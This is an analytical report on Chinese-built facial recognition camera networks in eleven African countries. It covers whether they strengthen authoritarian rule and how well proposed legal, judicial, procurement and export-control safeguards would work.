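*Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary by Stanford's centre for research on democracy (CDDRL), describes Huawei's projects as one mechanism behind the worldwide shift towards autocracy. This goes further than Carter and Carter's results, which show more online repression in countries that were already autocracies but don't show that Huawei turned democracies into autocracies.

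### What has happened in the 11 countries?

Mauritius has the most cameras per person of the 10 countries with a known number, and V-Dem now classes it as becoming more democratic. According to Democracy Without Borders, it is one of three countries that V-Dem added to this group for 2025. A dense camera network therefore need not prevent a democratic recovery. But the classification came after voters removed the government that had bought the cameras, so the system may still have done harm under that government.

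Elections are a more direct test of whether rulers have become harder to remove. Governing parties lost power in Nigeria in 2015 and in Senegal and Mauritius in 2024, after each country had bought a large system. Nigeria's result is weak evidence because most of its cameras had stopped working. Zambia's opposition won in 2021, but ZTE had not yet finished the system there.

The ruling parties or presidents of Algeria, Egypt, Mozambique, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe have stayed in power. All six countries already had governments that were very hard to vote out before the cameras arrived. This pattern fits the view that existing institutions matter more than the technology, but one would also expect it if the cameras had no effect.

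A fall in a country's democracy score after it installed cameras would not prove that the cameras caused it either, because democracy has been declining in much of the world. For 2025, V-Dem counted 44 countries becoming more autocratic and only 18 becoming more democratic. If someone picked 11 of those 62 countries at random, nine or more would be in decline nearly a third of the time. So even a fall in nine of the 11 camera-buying countries would be weak evidence that the cameras made governments more authoritarian.

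Africa's sharpest democratic declines between 2019 and 2024 have a more obvious cause than surveillance. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, linked them to military takeovers in the Sahel and central Africa, Semafor reports. The military regimes named in the article, Burkina Faso, Mali and Guinea, are not among the 11 countries in the report.

Eleven countries are enough to disprove a very strong claim, such as that camera networks always make governments harder to remove, but too few to estimate an average effect, especially when installation dates are uncertain and some systems barely worked.

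### The case for doubt

Gagliardone argued in 2020 that more Chinese finance had not made African countries more authoritarian or led them to adopt a Chinese model of the internet. Ethiopia had borrowed far more from China for telecommunications than any other African country, yet in 2019 the American organisation Freedom House called it an encouraging example of democratic progress. The progress did not last, and civil war began in 2020, but Chinese telecommunications equipment is not an obvious cause of either change.

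Gagliardone also contrasted the reputation of Chinese surveillance technology with its "chaotic implementation" in Africa. The idle cameras in Nigeria and Mozambique support this.

This argument relies on lending patterns and case studies, not on a statistical comparison like Carter and Carter's. Gagliardone accepts that Chinese support can have political consequences even without any plan to export a model. The loans strengthened governments rather than private companies or civil society, which could shift the balance of power towards the state even in a democracy. Both Gagliardone and Carter and Carter think domestic politics largely determines what a government does with the technology, so they disagree less than it first appears.

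Authoritarian governments also have older methods that work without AI. *Don't Blame China for the Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Africa* (2021), published by the American foreign policy think tank FPRI, lists internet shutdowns, taxes on social media and prison sentences for criticising the government online. Uganda's government shut down the internet and arrested large numbers of opponents around the January 2026 election. A government that can already do this may gain little extra control from cameras.

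### What searchable records change

The best reply to the sceptics is that software greatly reduces the work of surveillance, as the journalist Khalid Bencherif argues in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*. Governments have long kept more records than their staff could read. Even the Soviet KGB did not have enough officers to read every report it received. AI lets governments search their records in seconds.

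Senegal's nearly 500 street cameras would record about 12,000 hours of video a day if they all ran continuously. Watching all of it at normal speed would take 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. With facial recognition, a few officers could search for one person and check only the possible matches. A small security service could then spare the staff to look for local organisers it would previously have ignored.

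There is some evidence that this happens in China. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The savings would be smaller in a country with poor cameras, few stored photos or many false matches. Officers would still have to find and arrest anyone the system identified.

Bencherif overstates what is known about Africa by writing that the IDS research shows cameras clustered where opposition parties organise rather than where crime is highest. The published evidence for that pattern is weak, but the argument about cost does not depend on where the cameras are.

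## Which safeguards are proposed, and would they work?

The IDS researchers want legal limits on how police use the cameras, checks before governments buy more of them, and remedies for people whom the systems harm. Most of these safeguards exist somewhere, with mixed results. They tend to work where courts or regulators can overrule the government, so they would probably help more in Kenya or Mauritius than in Egypt or Rwanda.

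Kenya will soon provide a test of whether the proposed safeguards work. In June 2026 its interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, announced a facial recognition system for six cities that could cost 25 billion shillings (about $190 million), nearly as much as the researchers counted for all of Kenya's spending so far. The system will link street cameras to the photographs in national identity records, according to Kamau's *Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First* (2026). Its main stated aim is to identify people who loot and commit violence at protests, according to Capital FM's *Govt Plans Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest "Goons"* (2026).

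Murkomen also said that Kenya has no system to match footage with identity records, and that investigators often look through footage by hand and ask the public to name suspects. If so, the police could not have used the identity register to identify people in the crowds of 2024 and 2025. But Murkomen is a minister who wants a new system, so he has a reason to understate what the police can already do.

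### A specific law

The first recommendation Biometric Update lists is a law defining the permitted uses of surveillance in public spaces. It addresses the lack of rules on whom the police may look for. The law would need to list the crimes that justify a face search, specify who can add people to a watchlist, and set penalties for officers who break the rules.

The Kenyan plan shows how much a law's effect depends on its wording. Murkomen said that the hired "goons" "may appear harmless at first" and blend into crowds, so the police could find them only by scanning everyone. A law that allowed facial recognition "to prevent violence at protests" would permit that scanning. A narrower law might let the police search recorded footage only for a specific suspect, such as the person who set fire to a particular shop.

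Even a narrow law works only if someone enforces it. In 2022 New Orleans limited police use of facial recognition to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes. The *Washington Post* revealed in 2025 that officers had for about two years been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras.

### Limits on stored data

According to Biometric Update, the recommendation is to limit how long technology providers keep data. Deleting data quickly makes it harder to reconstruct someone's past movements. Limiting how long the police keep their own copies matters at least as much, because the police are the ones who might look up a critic.

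A sensible rule could let police keep video for 30 days, in case someone reports a crime late, but require them to delete face templates and number plates immediately if they match nothing on a watchlist. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down two state laws on plate readers, partly because they did not ensure that police immediately deleted plates that matched nothing. German states rewrote their laws and police kept using plate readers, so police apparently still found them useful.

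### A judge's approval

The researchers want judges to authorise "certain kinds of monitoring". This would address the problem of an officer looking up a protester or a debtor without anyone's approval.

A judge could approve adding someone to a watchlist, tracing a named person's movements, or searching the identity register, but could not approve each of the millions of face comparisons made every day. Register searches need particular care because they compare so many faces that they can easily return the wrong people.

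Judges also depend on what the police tell them. In 2010 South African officers got a judge's permission to tap the phones of two *Sunday Times* journalists by giving false names and pretending that the phones belonged to suspected criminals. The need for a judge's approval did not protect the journalists at the time, but it left paperwork that later helped to expose the deception.

### Independent oversight

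No outside body is known to check the search logs in any of the 11 countries. To be effective, such a body would need its own budget, leaders the president could not dismiss, and the right to enter a command centre unannounced and read the logs.

Sweden's regulator has real power over the police. In 2021 it fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about $300,000) because officers had used Clearview AI's facial recognition software unlawfully. Rwanda's regulator, which is also the national cyber security agency, seems unlikely to do the same.

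Allen Munoriyarwa, a journalism professor at Walter Sisulu University in South Africa, doubts that official oversight bodies are enough in a country like Zimbabwe. In a 2024 policy brief listed on the University of Glasgow's *Watching the watchers* page, he judged Zimbabwe's interception law "not fit for purpose". In *A civilian-driven model for surveillance oversight in Zimbabwe* (2026), he argues that intelligence agencies have become so powerful, militarised and political that civilians must help oversee them. Civilians would be harder to co-opt than a single official, but they could do little unless the agencies had to show them their records, which only the state can require.

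### Checks before buying

Wakabi told CIVICUS that governments should have to commission independent human rights impact assessments before they introduce new systems. An assessment would describe the threat, compare the cameras with alternatives such as street lighting or more patrols, and estimate how many innocent people the system would flag. None of the 11 governments commissioned one before introducing its system, and changing a network that a country has already borrowed money to build is much harder than changing a plan.

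Seattle similarly requires city departments to prepare a Surveillance Impact Report and give the public a chance to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before they deploy new surveillance technology (Edgelands Institute, 2024). In 2024 the city council approved police cameras and software for a real-time crime centre, although its civilian advisory group had raised serious concerns. The process did not stop the purchase, but it gave the public details that people in Kampala or Port Louis never received.

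An assessment has more force if a court can halt a project that lacks one, as Kenya's High Court did with identity cards in 2021. Critics of the six-city plan could use that ruling. Ngugi (2026) raised questions about oversight and data protection in *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* before Murkomen's announcement. Murkomen said on 24 June that procurement was in its final stages and deployment would follow within three to six months, which leaves little time to answer them.

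Such a halt may be temporary. Courts also stopped Kenya's next digital identity scheme, Maisha Namba, in 2023 and 2024. *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the halt ended in August 2024 and the rollout is continuing.

The researchers also recommend open procurement, to prevent secret deals like the one in Mauritius. A government would invite competing bids and publish the price, the supplier, the financing and what the software can do.

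Governments can use national security exemptions to keep surveillance contracts secret. Ukraine publishes most public contracts online but kept its military's wartime purchases secret. In 2023 journalists revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to pay inflated prices for soldiers' food, and parliament then required it to publish the prices of non-lethal goods. The 11 governments could likewise publish camera prices without revealing whom the police are looking for.

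### Redress

The researchers want people harmed by errors or abuse to have easy ways to seek redress. Kenya's system looked like the strongest of the 11 on paper, but a recent ruling has weakened it. *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the High Court set aside an award of 1.25 million shillings (about $9,700) in a dispute over a private clinic's cameras because the clinic had not received a hearing.

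The judge added that Kenya's Data Protection Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages. The complaint returns to the regulator in January 2027, and the order concerning the clinic's cameras still stands. If other judges agree about damages, a person misidentified by the police may have to sue, which costs more and takes longer than complaining to the regulator.

A lawsuit can change police practice as well as win compensation. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition misidentified him. In 2024 the city paid $300,000 to settle his case and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition search alone. But Williams had learned that the police used facial recognition in his case, while a person arrested in Kampala might never find out if it was used in theirs.

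### Keeping data in the country

The researchers want contracts that protect data sovereignty and limit data transfers abroad. Such contracts would address deals like Zimbabwe's, under which biometric data goes to a Chinese company.

Storing data locally is not enough to protect it. In 2021 Senegal's president ordered government data moved to the new state data centre at Diamniadio, but Huawei had equipped the centre, with funding from a Chinese loan. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Ethiopia had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union denied it. If the report was right, keeping the servers in Ethiopia did not protect the data.

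So a useful contract would also give the government the encryption keys, require it to approve and log each remote maintenance session, and let independent engineers inspect the equipment. The police would need trained staff to do this, and training went badly for Kenya's first system. These clauses would protect the data only from foreigners. A government that kept every recording in the country could still use the recordings to find its critics.

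### Exporters, lenders and donors

Wakabi wants exporting states and donors to tighten controls on the sale and financing of surveillance systems. This could help where an African government does not want to restrain itself, because a supplier or lender could refuse the deal.

The EU's 2021 export rules require licences for some surveillance technology and can also cover unlisted equipment that may be used for internal repression, but they do not apply to sales by Chinese companies from China. The US has restricted exports to Huawei and Hikvision since 2019. These restrictions limit what American companies can sell to the two firms, not what the firms can sell to African police, and Huawei has continued to win contracts.

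Export controls would make a large difference only if China acted, and there is little sign that it would. CSIS reports that China is encouraging African countries to adopt smart city systems, and that Huawei has its own financing programme for them. It might be more realistic for borrowers to ask China Eximbank to finance the police radios and broadband without the facial recognition. The bank has funded plenty of telecommunications equipment, so it might well agree.

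Western institutions could start by checking the human rights risks of the projects they fund. Uganda's loan from Standard Chartered shows that some of the money for cameras comes from banks in countries that could require such checks. The European Ombudsman found in 2022 that the European Commission could not show it had properly assessed the human rights risks of aid projects that gave African states surveillance capabilities.

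The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted a resolution in 2025 to guide technology companies on transparent human rights impact assessments, according to Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026). The commission has little power to enforce its resolutions. In 2024 it urged states to keep the internet open around elections, but Cameroon cut communications from 23 October to 7 November 2025.

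### What civil society can do

Wakabi advises civil society groups to document abuses, raise awareness, and offer digital security support and legal help. Legal help has the best record so far. Civil society groups brought the Kenyan identity cases of 2020 and 2021, and SERAP obtained the Nigerian equipment figures through a lawsuit.

Digital security training is less useful against street cameras than against spyware, because encrypting a phone does not stop a camera from recording its owner's face. Groups could instead map cameras, help people request their own data, and collect arrest records that mention footage. This would gradually provide missing evidence, though collecting it would be dangerous in some of the 11 countries.

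### Could a new law make things worse?

Bulelani Jili warns, CMS reports, that governments use legislation to legitimise surveillance. This is a serious objection to the main recommendation. The lack of clear rules is currently the best legal argument against the cameras. A vague law would weaken that argument, and opponents would then have to persuade a judge that the system is unnecessary or disproportionate, questions on which judges often defer to the police.

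Something like this happened in Britain, where South Wales Police lost the *Bridges* case because its rules on facial recognition were too vague, then rewrote the rules and resumed using it. Police in England and Wales scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, over nine times the number in the earlier Welsh deployments. The new rules limit who can be on a watchlist, but they also made it easier for police to expand their use of facial recognition.

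Zambia's 2025 cyber laws require officers to get a High Court order before they intercept communications. Global Network Initiative's *Scrutinizing Zambia's New Cyber Law Regime in the Shadow of RightsCon* calls this a meaningful safeguard "on its face". But the laws also allow some oral requests without a warrant, send all lawful interception through one centre, and put the new cyber security agency under the general direction of the president.

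Kenya has a better example of restraint. A 2025 amendment let a state committee block websites without a court's approval. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the High Court struck down this power in July 2026 for violating freedom of expression, media freedom and freedom of religion. Because the court used the constitution to stop an abuse that a statute allowed, the quality of a country's courts may matter more than the number of its statutes.

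In South Africa, a court victory against surveillance was only partial. The Constitutional Court stopped bulk interception in 2021 because no law authorised it. Parliament then passed a law that restored the power with more supervision than before, and the president signed it in 2025.

Jili's objection is best read as a warning about weak laws, not a rejection of all regulation. In the 2023 paper for DFRLab, Jili was worried about the gap between the adoption of new surveillance tools and "robust regulatory measures". A law would be hard to use merely to legitimise surveillance if it named prohibited uses, let outsiders inspect the logs and expired unless parliament renewed it. If a government offers only a broad authorisation, campaigners may do better to oppose it so that they can still argue that the cameras have no legal basis.

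### Rules or a ban?

The 2026 recommendations, as Biometric Update and Wakabi describe them, are mostly about rules. The network's 2023 study, by contrast, called for abolishing "rights-violating surveillance technologies", according to the Institute of Development Studies.

The researchers may not have changed their position. The 2023 study also covered spyware, for which a ban may be more appropriate, and a technology that passed the three-part test would not be "rights-violating". Roberts still objects to mass surveillance. Strict rules can also have the same effect as a partial ban. For example, a law that allowed only targeted searches would effectively prohibit permanent live recognition across a city.

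A ban is simpler to explain and leaves officials less room to stretch an exception. Police can still evade it, as in San Francisco, which banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but officers later asked other forces to run searches for them. Outsiders also cannot tell by looking at a camera whether it is running facial recognition software. A ban on buying the software would be easier to check, because purchases leave contracts and payment records.

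Banning live facial recognition seems unlikely to do much harm, given how little evidence there is that it reduces crime. Police could still use ordinary footage, which may be all they needed to trace the gunmen who attacked Uganda's transport minister. The strongest case for an exception is an emergency such as a kidnapping. A moratorium would be a reasonable compromise, with live recognition switched off until a government has passed a law, tested the software on its own population and published the results.

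### What has happened since March 2026?

None of the 11 countries appears to have passed a law on facial recognition or suspended its use since the report came out. The table lists the main developments.

| Country | Date in 2026 | Event | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | March | Defence ministry signs a $190 million memorandum for an AI security network | Expansion |
| Uganda | May | President sends officials on leave over payments for camera maintenance | Corruption |
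| Kenya | June | Minister announces facial recognition in six cities | Expansion |
| Mozambique | June | Government approves a traffic code that provides for road cameras | Expansion, with a promise to use them only for traffic |
| Kenya | July | High Court strikes down website blocking without a court's approval | Rights |
| Mauritius | Around August | Politician complains about the renewal of a Safe City contract | Procurement |
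| Mauritius | September | Police question the former prime minister about phone tapping | Rights |
| Uganda | October | Parliamentary committee investigates the vehicle tracking deal | Procurement and access to data |
| Nigeria | November | House of Representatives investigates the Abuja cameras | Missing or wasted money |
| Kenya | November | High Court sets aside an award over a clinic's cameras | Redress |

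In Mauritius, Dev Sunassy of the political movement Linion Moris took the complaint to the Financial Crimes Commission, according to Le Mauricien's *FCC*. The complaint concerns the procedures around the renewal and does not prove wrongdoing. Le Mauricien's *Misie Moustass Leaks* reports that detectives questioned Pravind Jugnauth, prime minister until 2024, under the country's cybercrime law. Jugnauth objected to how they were conducting the inquiry.

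Much of this scrutiny is about money. Members of parliament who show little interest in privacy may still want to know why a $460 million network does not work. An inquiry into that can force the government to publish contracts, but it could also recommend buying better cameras.

### Who would pass these rules?

A government that uses cameras against its opponents has little reason to limit them. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has argued that politicians who expect to lose power accept strong courts because the courts may later protect them from their successors. By the same logic, limits on cameras are most likely where elections regularly change the government.

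Senegal's governing party has reason to adopt safeguards, because it says it suffered repression under the last president and it could lose a future election. It also controls parliament, so it should be able to pass them. But Zambia's UPND was in a similar position in 2021 and still completed the camera system it had condemned, which suggests that politicians object less to surveillance once they run it.

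Courts can sometimes force a reluctant government to act, as Kenya's did over the identity system in 2020. Mauritius's new government has been willing to investigate surveillance under the old one, though it also has a political interest in doing so. Algeria, Egypt and Rwanda face no comparable pressure from within, and a law passed there is more likely to be the kind Jili warns about. Refusing to sell or finance new systems would do more in those countries, but the main supplier and lender is China.
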